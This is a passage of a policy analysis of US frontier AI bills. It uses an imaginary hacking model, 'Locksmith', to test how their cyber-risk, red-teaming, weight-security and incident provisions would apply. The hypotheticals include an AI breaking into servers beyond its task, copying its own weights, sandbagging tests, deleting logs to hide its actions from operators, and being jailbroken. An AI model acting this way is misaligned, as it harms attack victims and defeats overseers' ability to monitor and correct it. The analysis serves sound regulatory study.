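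The baseline excludes earlier frontier models as long as they remain above the threshold, however widely they have spread, so a developer can't defend a new model by pointing out that a rival's is just as dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* supports this exclusion, particularly for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. If each new model were allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the risk could grow exponentially.

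The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes the opposite view. It recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the model only offers what is already cheap and easy to get. This makes sense for a single decision. If criminals already have a free covered model as good as Locksmith, banning Locksmith protects hardly anyone and deprives defenders of a useful tool. For a series of decisions, the bill's approach is probably safer, because one dangerous frontier model can't be used to justify releasing the next.

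Earlier frontier models can still affect the baseline indirectly. Someone could use one to write a hacking tool and give the tool to people who have never used the model. A smaller company could use a frontier model's answers to train a model that falls below the threshold.

Congress could also accidentally add models to the baseline by raising the compute threshold. Epoch AI expects so many models to pass any fixed threshold that regulators will have to either oversee them all or raise it. If Congress raised it to 10^27 operations, every model between the old and new thresholds would stop being covered. People in the baseline group could then use all of those models, and the next model's measured uplift would immediately fall.

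Even with a settled baseline, the office would have to decide how large an increase matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises measuring increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Cyberattacks are more common than the other risks on the bill's list, so a small percentage rise would mean many more of them. If criminals carry out 10,000 ransomware attacks a year, a 5% rise means 500 more attacks. The bill requires the test to detect risk that is "increased compared to baseline risk", but it doesn't set a minimum increase or a unit for measuring it.

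### What the bill means by "cyber"

The senators did not define "cyber", although they borrowed definitions of "alien" and "Executive agency" from existing laws and explained in detail what counts as a data centre. They also combined "cyber" with different nouns in different provisions.

| Wording | Where it appears | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | Findings | Nothing directly; the findings explain why a law is needed |
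| Cyber capabilities | Definition of a covered model | Which specialist models the bill covers |
| Cybersecurity threats | Purposes of the office | What the office oversees |
| Cyber threat | Baseline risk | What the test compares |
| Cyber risks | Test, rubrics and power to prohibit | What can get a model banned |

The ban depends on the term "cyber risks", which could be as narrow as "weapon" or as broad as "cybersecurity threats". A "weapon" suggests something like a program built to wreck a power station, while "cybersecurity threats" ordinarily include phishing, stolen passwords and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. A developer's lawyers would cite the findings to argue that Congress was worried about weapons, and the office's lawyers would cite its purposes to argue for the broader meaning. The office probably has the better case, since findings explain a law without imposing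 duties, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

The office can prohibit a model only if the risk is one "to national security", a limit that does not apply to the test. Locksmith's test could therefore measure how much the model helps a gang lock up one hospital's records, but the office might struggle to justify a ban on that ground alone. A ban would be much easier to justify if the risk were a wave of attacks on hundreds of hospitals.

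The Under Secretary would have to settle most of this in the regulations, the test and the rubrics within a year, which looks optimistic. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies have to report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Leaving the word open would help regulators keep up with new methods of attack, because they can update a test more quickly than Congress can amend a law. But it could also lead the office to stretch the word, because the office cannot require the evaluation for risks outside the five. An Under Secretary who worried about AI-written scams, for example, would have a reason to classify them as cyber.

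It is also unclear whether the test would cover autonomous hacking. MacKenzie's announcement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, described the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The senators' findings mention only misuse by bad actors, terrorists and hostile states. Their baseline is about what a person can do, so it doesn't help in judging a model that breaks into a computer system unprompted.

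MacKenzie's reading could still apply to the test itself, because "outputs that pose cyber risks" need not come from a malicious request. The office could give Locksmith an innocent job, such as speeding up a shop's website, and see whether it broke into a supplier's server along the way. The bill would permit this test but not require it.

### From notice to appeal

To see how the deadlines fit together, suppose the bill had become law on 2 January 2025 and every official had used all the time allowed.

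| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | The bill becomes law |
| 1 July 2025 | Last day to set up the office (180 days) |
| 2 January 2026 | Last day to finish the test, rubrics and regulations (one year) |
| 4 March 2026 | The office accepts written notice that the developer wants to deploy Locksmith, along with the test results |
| 1 June 2026 | Last day of the 90-day review |
| 6 June 2026 | Last day to tell the developer about a ban (five days) |
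| 15 June 2026 | The office receives a request for a re-review, after the developer has added safeguards |
| 12 September 2026 | Last day of the re-review (90 days) |
| 17 September 2026 | Last day to tell the developer the result (five days) |
| 21 September 2026 | The developer appeals to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 20 December 2026 | Last day for the Secretary to decide (90 days) |

During the first review, officials would score the test results using the rubrics, decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check whether it had followed the bill's other rules. To ban Locksmith, the Under Secretary would have to find that it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security in at least one of the five categories. The developer would be entitled to an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary thought appropriate.

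Telling the developer within the five-day deadline is one of the two conditions for a ban. If the office finished its review on 1 June and sent its decision on 8 June, the developer could argue that the ban was invalid.

A developer could also go straight to the Secretary, since the bill doesn't require a re-review first. The office must carry out a re-review when a developer asks for one, and give it priority. The bill doesn't limit how many times a developer can ask. The ban stays in force in the meantime, so in the example Locksmith would stay off the market from June until at least September.

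If the Secretary confirms the ban, the bill provides no further way to challenge it. The developer could probably sue under the general law that lets courts review agency decisions, but the senators didn't specify which court would hear the case or who would have to prove what. A House bill from July 2026, by contrast, would require the government to justify an order restricting a frontier model and would send disputes to the federal courts in Washington, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026).

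The Under Secretary would have to fine a developer that violated the ban up to $1 million a day. If the developer sold access to Locksmith for 30 days, the total could reach $30 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so the stronger threat is the prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) says both the daily fine and the prison term apply to "known violations", but the bill requires knowledge only for the prison term. A developer that broke a rule by mistake could still owe the fine.

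The prison term also has a gap. It applies only after a ban, the office can ban a model only after a review, and it can begin a review only when a developer sends notice. A developer that released Locksmith without sending notice would therefore risk the daily fine and a lawsuit from the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to stop the release, but nobody would go to prison under the bill. In theory, a company that expected a ban would be safer from prosecution if it never sent the notice, though a judge's order would soon make that risky.

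### Whether the developer has to wait

Suppose Locksmith's developer doesn't want to wait until June. The office accepts the notice on Wednesday, 4 March, and the developer publishes the weights the next day. This doesn't seem to violate anything in the bill.

The developer must run the test before deployment, submit the results and give written notice, and it has done all three. The 90-day deadline applies only to the office. Section 9 bans deploying a model that the Under Secretary "has" prohibited, and on 5 March the Under Secretary hasn't prohibited anything. No clause requires a developer to hold a model back while a review is pending.

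According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*, however, developers "would have to provide" the office with a 90-day window. The sponsors' announcement is closer to the bill's text, since it says the bill gives the window to the Under Secretary. The sponsors may well have assumed that developers would wait, because the bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review" and would make little sense if they didn't.

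Regulators could close the gap because Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the duties in that section, including the duty to give notice. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would cover the 90-day review and the five days for announcing the result. The rule would probably survive a legal challenge, although a developer could argue that Congress would have written such an important rule itself. However, the 90 days begin only when the office accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for acceptance. If the waiting period also began at acceptance, a slow office could delay a release by not processing the notice.

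Without a waiting period, the effect of a ban depends on how the developer releases the model. If Locksmith runs on the developer's own servers, a ban in June could still work, because continuing to provide access would probably count as deploying the model, and the developer can switch it off. If the developer published the weights in March, a ban in June would not bring back the copies people had already downloaded. The March release wouldn't be a crime either, because no ban was in force at the time.

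The sponsors compared the evaluations to reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the framework had also suggested as a model for an interagency body. The comparison is weakest after a developer publishes a model's weights, because no one can recall them, whereas the president can order a foreign investor to sell a company it has already bought.

Many developers would wait anyway, because customers don't want to build a product on a model that might be withdrawn, and few executives would want to explain to the Senate why they hadn't waited. These pressures are stronger on large companies with a hosted service to protect than on someone who only wants to publish the weights.

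### From a licence to a power to prohibit

Because a power to prohibit replaced the licence, official inaction would allow a model's release instead of blocking it. The Under Secretary "may" review a model after receiving notice but doesn't have to.

The sponsors described this as a "presumption of approval", a phrase that FedScoop and the Center for AI Policy repeated but that doesn't appear in the bill. The phrase describes the default fairly, since officials have to make a finding before they can block a release. But the bill has no rule for evenly balanced evidence. If half the testers thought Locksmith's safeguards were adequate and half didn't, a true presumption of approval would require the office to allow the release, whereas the bill leaves the choice to the Under Secretary.

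How often the office used its power would depend heavily on its staff. The bill allowed it to hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointments and pay. The Center for AI Policy expected 50 technical experts, but the bill set 50 only as a limit on this kind of hiring and did not guarantee that many staff. Each of the eight partner agencies would also lend at least one employee. The bill authorised $50 million, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

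The Institute for Security and Technology discusses the same weakness in a later proposal, under which developers could release a model if government evaluators missed their deadline. It concludes that the evaluators' capacity to keep up limits how effective such a check can be. The problem is worse in the 2024 bill, where a busy office could skip the review.

The senators also dropped the framework's tiers, including the licence for vetted customers only. The bill lets the Under Secretary prohibit deployment but doesn't mention allowing it with conditions. The office and the developer could probably negotiate a similar result. The office would ban Locksmith and explain that identity checks on customers would solve the problem, and the developer would add the checks and ask for a re-review. It could take six months to reach an arrangement that a tiered licence would have allowed at the start.

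The bill also leaves the office with little to do after a model is released. Its power to prohibit depends on a review, and the first review must end within 90 days of the notice. If criminals found a way around Locksmith's refusals in the fifth month, the office would have no clear power to reopen the case. It might be able to review the model again when the developer released a new version, but the senators didn't specify how much a model must change to require a new test.

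## December 2024: security standards and reporting duties in the same bill

The 2024 bill also covers the months before release, when Locksmith exists only on its developer's computers. The developer would have to meet one set of standards for testing the model and another for securing it, and report to the new office on both. These duties would apply even if the company never planned to release the model.

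### Red-teaming during development

Section 5(b)(2) of the bill would give the Under Secretary a year to issue standards for red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques". The heads of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the Department of Energy would help write them.

The sponsors made this duty sound milder than it is in the bill. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) says the bill would "help" developers identify best practices for red-teaming, and FedScoop likewise reported an offer of assistance. Section 6 does let NIST, through its AI Safety Institute, give developers advice and technical help that they are free to ignore. But Section 8 separately requires developers to implement the red-teaming standards, and ignoring those could cost a developer up to $1 million a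 day.

The standards may "only address methods to mitigate" CBRN and cyber risks from models "during the development and training of such models". The pre-release test is also limited to CBRN and cyber risks. The phrase about development and training could refer to any precautions a developer takes during that period, or only to dangers that arise during it, such as a half-trained model attacking the company's own network. The first, broader reading is much more likely, because the clause goes on to include "data curation and processing", a stage at which there may not yet be a model that could pose a danger.

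Under the broader reading, the standards might require Locksmith's developer to look for collections of working exploits in the training data, test the model at intervals during training, and change its plans if a partly trained version began to write usable ransomware. Early tests have an advantage over a test just before release, because a developer that has already paid for the whole training run has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result.

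The bill counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, so the senators evidently wanted the duties to begin once a company sets out to pass the threshold. Taken literally, however, the definition of a covered model would defeat this purpose. Halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a model has used only 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and no outside user has access to it.

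The bill comes closest to covering autonomous hacking in its definition of red-teaming, which includes testing for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to the five risks. If red-teamers ask Locksmith to speed up a shop's website and it breaks into a supplier's server, they have found such a behaviour, although nobody misused the model. MIRI (2024) had asked for this kind of testing from the training stage onwards. The Under Secretary could include such testing in the standards but wouldn't have to.

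The red-teaming standards stop when development does, so a company that then kept Locksmith in-house would face no further compulsory tests.

### Protecting the weights

Section 7 addresses threats to the models themselves. It directs CISA to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards that developers must implement to safeguard model weights "and other sensitive information", which could include training data and details of the model's design. CISA's lead role is a notable change from the framework, which did not list its parent department among the candidates to run the oversight.

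The bill therefore covers both cyber harms that a model may cause and cyber threats to the model itself, and it puts different officials in charge of each.

| | Red-teaming standards | Model security standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | Harm that the model could cause | Theft or leaks of the model and related secrets |
| **Lead official** | Under Secretary of Commerce | Director of CISA |
| **Other agencies** | NIST, CISA, Department of Energy | National Security Agency, NIST, the new office |
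| **Limit on subject** | CBRN and cyber risks only | None; a weather model above the threshold would count if it were general-purpose |
| **Deadline** | One year | None |

The two dangers also have different legal consequences. The office can ban a model because of the cyber risk it poses, but the obvious penalty for guarding it badly is a fine. Officials might plausibly argue that a poorly guarded Locksmith poses a cyber risk, since a thief could remove its refusals and use it to break into servers. However, the rubrics for the pre-release review concern dangerous outputs and don't mention theft.

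*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), gives two reasons to require developers to protect their files, even though developers already have commercial reasons to protect files that are so expensive to produce. Competition also rewards companies for cutting corners, and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied Locksmith, the developer would lose some of its lead over its rivals, but the hospitals and power companies that the thieves attacked next could lose far more, and the developer's commercial incentives don't reflect those losses.

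Section 7 doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, whose authors include Alstott, sets out five security levels. Keeping out an ordinary criminal gang takes much less effort than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, which can bribe an employee or plant one. MacKenzie's announcement for Americans for Responsible Innovation described the provisions as protection against "cyber attacks from foreign adversaries", but Section 7 doesn't name any attacker, so CISA could choose a modest level and still do what the bill requires.

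The bill also sets no deadline for CISA to write the security standards. It gives the office a year to set up procedures for reporting on them, which implies that the standards should exist by then, but developers would have nothing to comply with until CISA acted. The words "develop or identify" might shorten the wait by letting CISA adopt existing guidance, and there is plenty of it. Mitch and colleagues found that leading developers' own security policies cite several different standards, including NIST's catalogue of security controls and guidance from the National Security Agency.

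Section 7 requires developers to safeguard the weights without specifying from whom. CISA could therefore require measures to stop Locksmith from copying its own weights to another server, as MIRI had recommended. The framework omitted this danger and aimed to keep models from being "leaked prematurely or stolen" (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024), which suggests a careless employee or a human thief. MIRI warned that defences against self-copying might be expensive and slow to build, and wanted standards to require them well before any model could escape, so the missing deadline is especially unhelpful here.

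The bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so Section 7 presumably requires the developer to guard them only until publication. But anyone who fine-tunes a covered model is also a developer. Read literally, the bill would require a firm with six employees that adapts a published model to implement standards for guarding a file that is mostly public already. CISA could exempt such firms, and probably should. Mitch and colleagues found that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees report that federal security rules for defence contractors are a significant barrier.

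### Three groups that would report to the office

Developers would report on how they implement both sets of standards. The office's procedures for the security standards "may also include" ways to verify what a developer reports. The bill has no such clause for red-teaming, although a pre-release review would check compliance with all its requirements. A company that used Locksmith only in-house would never face that review, so the office might have to rely on the company's own account of its red-teaming.

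MIRI had told the senators that AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework" and wanted outside audits of their security. The bill permits audits but doesn't require them. Mitch and colleagues outline a compulsory scheme that closely resembles the bill's, with a Commerce Department office and thresholds based on training compute. Their version adds in-person inspections, whistleblower protections and penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break into the company. A penetration test could reveal a security weakness that a truthful compliance report leaves out because nobody at the company knows about it.

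Data centre owners would have to report facilities with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The bill omits "at least" but surely means it. The report would need to include only the facility's location and the owner's name. This would show officials where somebody could train a frontier model, but not who was training one or when. If Locksmith's developer rented the computers, the report would name the data centre's owner instead of the developer.

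Cloud computing providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to follow know-your-customer standards when they deal with foreign persons, and report on how they do so. At a minimum, they would collect the customer's name, internet address where applicable, and ultimate owners, and record where the customer will use the product. The standards would also have to cover "identifying and reporting on" customers or transactions that could endanger national security.

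These checks are narrower than the framework's in one respect. The framework called for sellers to vet their customers generally, "particularly" foreign ones, whereas the bill's standards apply only to transactions with foreign persons. The bill counts any company organised under American law as a US person. A hostile group could therefore register a company in Delaware and rent chips through it, and the bill would not require the seller to ask who owned the company. A careful seller might ask anyway, since it has to work out which customers are foreign, but the group would have registered in Delaware so that its company appeared to be American.

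In another respect the checks are much broader, because the bill sets no minimum for cloud services, while the framework covered large amounts of computing hardware. A designer in Lisbon who rents a small American server to host a bakery's website would count as a foreign customer unless the Under Secretary exempted small accounts. The bill omits the framework's duty to report large purchases or heavy use, although that duty would have been better at identifying someone training a frontier model.

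### Attacks, thefts and the start of training

The bill doesn't require a developer to report a cyberattack that someone carries out with its model. Suppose the gang from the hospital raid subscribes to Locksmith, and the developer later finds the gang's requests in its records. The developer wouldn't have to report them, because its reporting duty covers only how it implements the standards. The cloud providers' know-your-customer duty probably wouldn't apply to a Locksmith subscription either, because it covers services on which customers run their own software. The hospital might report the raid under other laws, but it probably wouldn't know which model the gang had used.

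The bill doesn't require a developer to report the theft of its weights either. If thieves copied Locksmith in March, the developer could truthfully report in April that it had implemented every security standard. Other developers that used the same defences would get no warning, and officials couldn't prepare hospitals for attacks that used a version of Locksmith that no longer refused requests.

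CISA might be able to close the gap for theft by making incident reports part of its security standards. All three compliance schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline include incident reporting. Reporting a theft could help protect the developer's next model and other companies' models, even though it wouldn't safeguard the weights already stolen. The gap for misuse is harder to close because the red-teaming standards cover only development and training. The office couldn't easily use them to demand a report on a cyberattack on a hospital months after release. In 2026, senators proposed explicit duties to report incidents.

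The bill also drops the framework's notice before training and requires notice only from someone who wants to deploy a model. An official could therefore first hear of Locksmith after its training had ended, when the red-teaming standards could do no more good.

The Secretary of Commerce could restore part of the notice by regulation. Section 8 allows the Secretary to set timelines for developers' reports, so a rule might require a company to explain its red-teaming and security plans to the office before starting a large training run. A company could object that it can't report on implementing standards for a model it hasn't begun to train, but it could have secured its servers by then.

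### Fifty million dollars and borrowed staff

The bill authorises a single sum of $50 million for the new office, with no set period and no amount for later years. If the office employed 100 people at an average cost of $250,000 a year each, including overheads, it would use up the money in two years, before buying any computing time for its own tests. By comparison, a House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million every fiscal year for NIST's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

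The bill authorises no separate money for CISA, the National Security Agency or NIST, although CISA would lead the work on security standards. All three agencies would also have to lend the office at least one employee each for at least a year, so CISA would lose a specialist while taking on new work. The office might provide money or staff in return, but the bill doesn't require it to.

The bill requires the office to have technical experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. One borrowed expert from each agency would help the office know whom to call, but so few people couldn't write the pre-release test, the red-teaming standards, the know-your-customer standards and five kinds of reporting procedure in the first year. The office would need to hire quickly, despite the shortage of AI talent that Allen had described.

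The office might still be able to oversee developers because there are so few of them. Mitch and colleagues see the small number of frontier companies as an opportunity for closer, more tailored supervision. Cloud customers are the bigger burden. If every foreign account counted, providers could send the office far more information than its staff could read, and they could easily miss the one account that mattered. An exemption for small customers would help the office as much as the designer in Lisbon.

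Enforcement could also take up a lot of time, because the Under Secretary "shall" fine anyone who breaks a provision of the bill, from a developer with weak security to a data centre owner who forgets to file a form. The bill sets a maximum fine but no minimum, so a token fine would be possible. Mitch and colleagues found that security regulators in other industries usually let a company fix a problem first and punish only serious or repeated failures. The bill has no formal process for this, although the office could probably announce a grace period when it issued the standards.

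### Reception and lapse

Two advocacy groups welcomed the bill immediately. In MacKenzie's announcement, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a major step forward" and a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". The Center for AI Policy praised the know-your-customer rules and thought the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation".

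The claim about cost was premature, because nobody had written the standards. Modest security rules might only require what large developers already do. Rules strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service could change who may enter a building, how employees share code and how quickly a research team can work. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and expect compulsory government standards to achieve the highest security but also place the heaviest burden on industry. The added security may well justify that burden for a model like Locksmith.

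The bill seems to have attracted little public criticism, perhaps because few people expected the Senate to act on it in the fifteen days left. IBM and the free-market groups had objected mainly to licensing, which the senators had since dropped. In the announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, Moran said the bill followed feedback from the technology industry and others.

Seven months later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued more generally against this kind of law. It proposed that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

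Their proposal suits the security standards well because security is largely a property of the company, and a thief who gets into its network can take whatever is stored there. Under the bill, a large developer whose best model used 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duty to guard its weights, while a six-person firm that fine-tuned a larger published model would. A law aimed at large developers could place that duty on the large developer instead. The proposal suits red-teaming less well because testers have to examine a particular model, and a law that only named companies would still need a way to decide which of their models to test.

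Romney had hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" with the incoming administration. It lapsed on 3 January 2025 without a hearing or a vote. Romney, who hadn't sought re-election, left the Senate the same day. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists the bill's introduction as the only action. On 20 January, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the order's reporting duties.

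The Center for AI Policy later wrote that Romney's retirement had "somewhat overshadowed" the bill and urged other members of Congress to take it up. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan were still in the Senate, but none appears to have reintroduced it by autumn 2026. Young and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, did plan to reintroduce a gentler 2024 bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Under that bill, NIST's testing centre, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop voluntary standards with industry.

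## September 2025: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

Hawley and Blumenthal had started work on AI oversight before Romney's group did. They led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and announced a framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal called it a "milestone" and hoped to finish a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year. The two senators introduced the 2025 bill two years after announcing the framework.

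### The 2023 framework

The framework's main proposal was a licence from an independent oversight body. Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the senators' example was GPT-4) would have to register, as would companies whose models were used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants and would run a public database of significant incidents.

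The framework's text, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, doesn't mention cyberattacks. The harms it lists include breaches of privacy, civil rights violations, fake sexual images of real people and election interference. Its national security section comes closest to cyber risk, proposing export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Such controls could stop the developer of Locksmith, the imaginary hacking model, from selling it to a buyer in Beijing, but they would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in and copying the weights.

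Some supporters themselves cited cyber threats. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* justified licensing partly by AI's growing ability to scale up spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular victim.

The 2025 bill keeps the testing but drops the licence, the incident reports and the public database. It replaces the independent body with the Department of Energy. Licensing remains only as a measure the department must recommend to Congress.

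### A bill that names no weapon

The 2025 bill does not name cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The word "cyber" does not appear in the Senate text, even as part of a longer word. The 2024 bill limited its pre-release test to five named risks, whereas the 2025 bill opens with broad concerns about national security, public safety, the economy, civil liberties and jobs.

The sponsors described it in similarly broad terms. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal of "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gave loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries" as examples of what the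 tests would look for.

Most early accounts followed the sponsors' wording. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* repeated the bill's list of harms almost exactly. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, shortened the list to "weaponization and loss-of-control risks", which makes the bill sound more like its 2024 predecessor than it is. The bill never refers to the list of weapons in the earlier proposals, but a reader who knew those proposals could easily take "weaponization" as shorthand for it.

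In September 2026 the sponsors presented the same text as a response to hacking. In a letter asking for a vote, they warned of havoc in "our cyber infrastructure", Solender reported.

The broad wording would let the department test for dangers that nobody had thought of in 2025. But readers have to work out which cyber harms the bill covers, and its coverage is odd in places.

### Which hacks count as an adverse AI incident

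The bill addresses cyber harm mainly through the term "adverse AI incident". The term covers actual and attempted incidents that relate to an AI system and involve weaponization by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, a loss of control, scheming, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets.

The weaponization clause depends on who the attacker is. It covers foreign adversaries on a government list, foreign terrorist organisations that the State Department has designated, and "another adversary of the United States Government". If a hostile state's military used Locksmith to shut down a pipeline, the clause would plainly apply.

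Whether the bill covers espionage is less clear because it doesn't define weaponization. In mid-September 2025, two weeks before the bill's introduction, attackers used an autonomous AI agent in an operation that Anthropic later disclosed. Hassan and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to ask the Office of the National Cyber Director about it. Using an agent to copy files without damaging anything is certainly misuse, but a lawyer could argue that a tool for stealing isn't a weapon. The department would probably include espionage anyway, since the bill's opening section puts national security first.

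The clause requires only "a risk of weaponization", so it could also cover a failure of model security. If a hostile government's spies copied Locksmith's weights, that risk would exist before anybody used the model. But the department's tests would examine how Locksmith behaves, and wouldn't reveal whether its developer had left a server unsecured. Unlike the 2024 bill, this one sets no standards for guarding weights.

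The bill takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2001 law, published in the US Code on GovInfo. The definition covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would cripple security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Because it includes virtual systems, a cyberattack on a payment network could qualify even if it damaged no equipment.

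This clause applies regardless of the attacker's identity or motives. A criminal gang that locked a regional power grid's control systems would threaten the grid's reliability just as a foreign army would. Locksmith itself would too if it accidentally disrupted the grid while working for an honest customer.

The hard part is deciding what is vital. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among four enduring concerns, and the government's use of the term has widened over three decades. A strict reading of the definition probably excludes the single hospital in the earlier example, since losing its records wouldn't debilitate public health nationally. But federal agencies often think in terms of whole sectors, and an attack on one hospital can indicate that hundreds of others with the same software are vulnerable.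 The department could reasonably treat that as a threat to the health system.

The bill's definition of loss of control covers autonomous hacking more directly than anything in the earlier proposals. It lists seven kinds of scenario, any one of which qualifies. Locksmith meets one of them when it breaks into a supplier's server to speed up a shop's website, because it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Testers wouldn't have to show that Locksmith deceived anyone or meant any harm.

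The clause is also very broad. Another of the seven kinds is behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, and only the last kind mentions harm. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500 has had a loss-of-control incident. Unless the department set a minimum level of seriousness, the estimated likelihood of an incident would be close to 100% for almost every model.

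Scheming means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for instance by hiding its abilities or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism. This clause would apply if Locksmith deliberately did badly on a hacking test, or deleted the logs that showed its operator what it had done. A phishing message wouldn't qualify by itself, because it deceives its recipient, who is neither a designer nor an operator.

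The clause on civil liberties, competition and labour markets adds little coverage of cyber harm. AI-assisted hacking of thousands of journalists' phones would erode civil liberties, but because the bill joins the three items with "and", a developer's lawyer would argue that an incident has to damage all three.

### A ransomware attack on a furniture maker

A more ordinary crime would fall outside the definition. Suppose a ransomware gang subscribes to Locksmith, breaks into an Ohio furniture maker with 80 employees and locks its order records. The company loses $2 million and lays off ten people.

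The gang wants money and isn't hostile to the government. The clause lists hostile states and terrorist groups before "another adversary", so a court would probably conclude that the phrase doesn't cover an ordinary gang. It could cover the gang if the gang worked for one of those states. The factory isn't critical infrastructure on any sensible reading, and ten lost jobs are not a significant erosion of the labour market. Locksmith also hasn't schemed against its developer.

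Loss of control could still apply if the developer had set a rule against helping with break-ins and the gang got around it by posing as the factory's own engineers. Locksmith then arguably "deviates from rules established by human designers". On that reading, every successful jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) would count as a loss of control, and the bill would cover a great deal of ordinary cybercrime.

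The developer could reply that Locksmith followed its rules, which allow it to test a customer's own systems, and only misidentified the customer. The argument for coverage is weaker still if the developer never set a rule against break-ins. It also weakens if the gang downloads a published copy and retrains it to obey, because Locksmith then does what its operators want. Perversely, misuse would be more likely to count as an adverse incident when the model had better safeguards.

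| Event | Does it count? | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state's military uses Locksmith to shut down a pipeline | Yes | Weaponization; critical infrastructure |
| A gang locks the control systems of a regional power grid | Yes | Critical infrastructure |
| A gang locks a furniture maker's records | Probably not, unless Locksmith broke its developer's rules | Possibly loss of control |
| Locksmith breaks into a supplier's server unprompted | Yes | Loss of control |
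| Locksmith hides its hacking skill from testers | Yes | Scheming |
| A hostile state's spies steal Locksmith's weights | Probably | Weaponization |

The gap matters less for testing than it would for a reporting duty. The definition sets what the department's tests must measure, and a tester who sees Locksmith break into a practice server learns something about its usefulness to both armies and gangs. If Congress later used the same definition to decide which incidents developers had to report, the furniture maker's case could go unreported.

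The tests must produce data on the "likelihood" of adverse incidents, whereas the 2024 bill's test measured the increase over a baseline risk. For autonomous hacking, the calculation can be fairly simple. If Locksmith breaks into a system it shouldn't in 3 of 1,000 realistic jobs, and customers give it a million such jobs a day, the department should expect about 3,000 break-ins a day:

1,000,000 × 3/1,000 = 3,000

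For cyber misuse, the department would also need to know how many adversaries would try to use Locksmith and how often they would get past its safeguards. Red teams can measure how often the safeguards fail, but the department would have to estimate the number of adversaries from intelligence or guess. The bill also doesn't require the department to consider what attackers could do without the model. A new model that only matched a free hacking tool might add little danger under the 2024 bill's measure but still have a high likelihood of weaponization under this one.

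### Tests a developer must take but need not pass

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their purpose, so the developer of the weather model that the 2024 framework did not cover would have to take part.

The bill would require every covered developer to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy anything needed to carry it out. The bill's examples are the model's code, training data, weights, interface and details of its design and training. For Locksmith, the training data could show whether the developer had collected working exploits, and the weights would let government testers run the model on their own machines.

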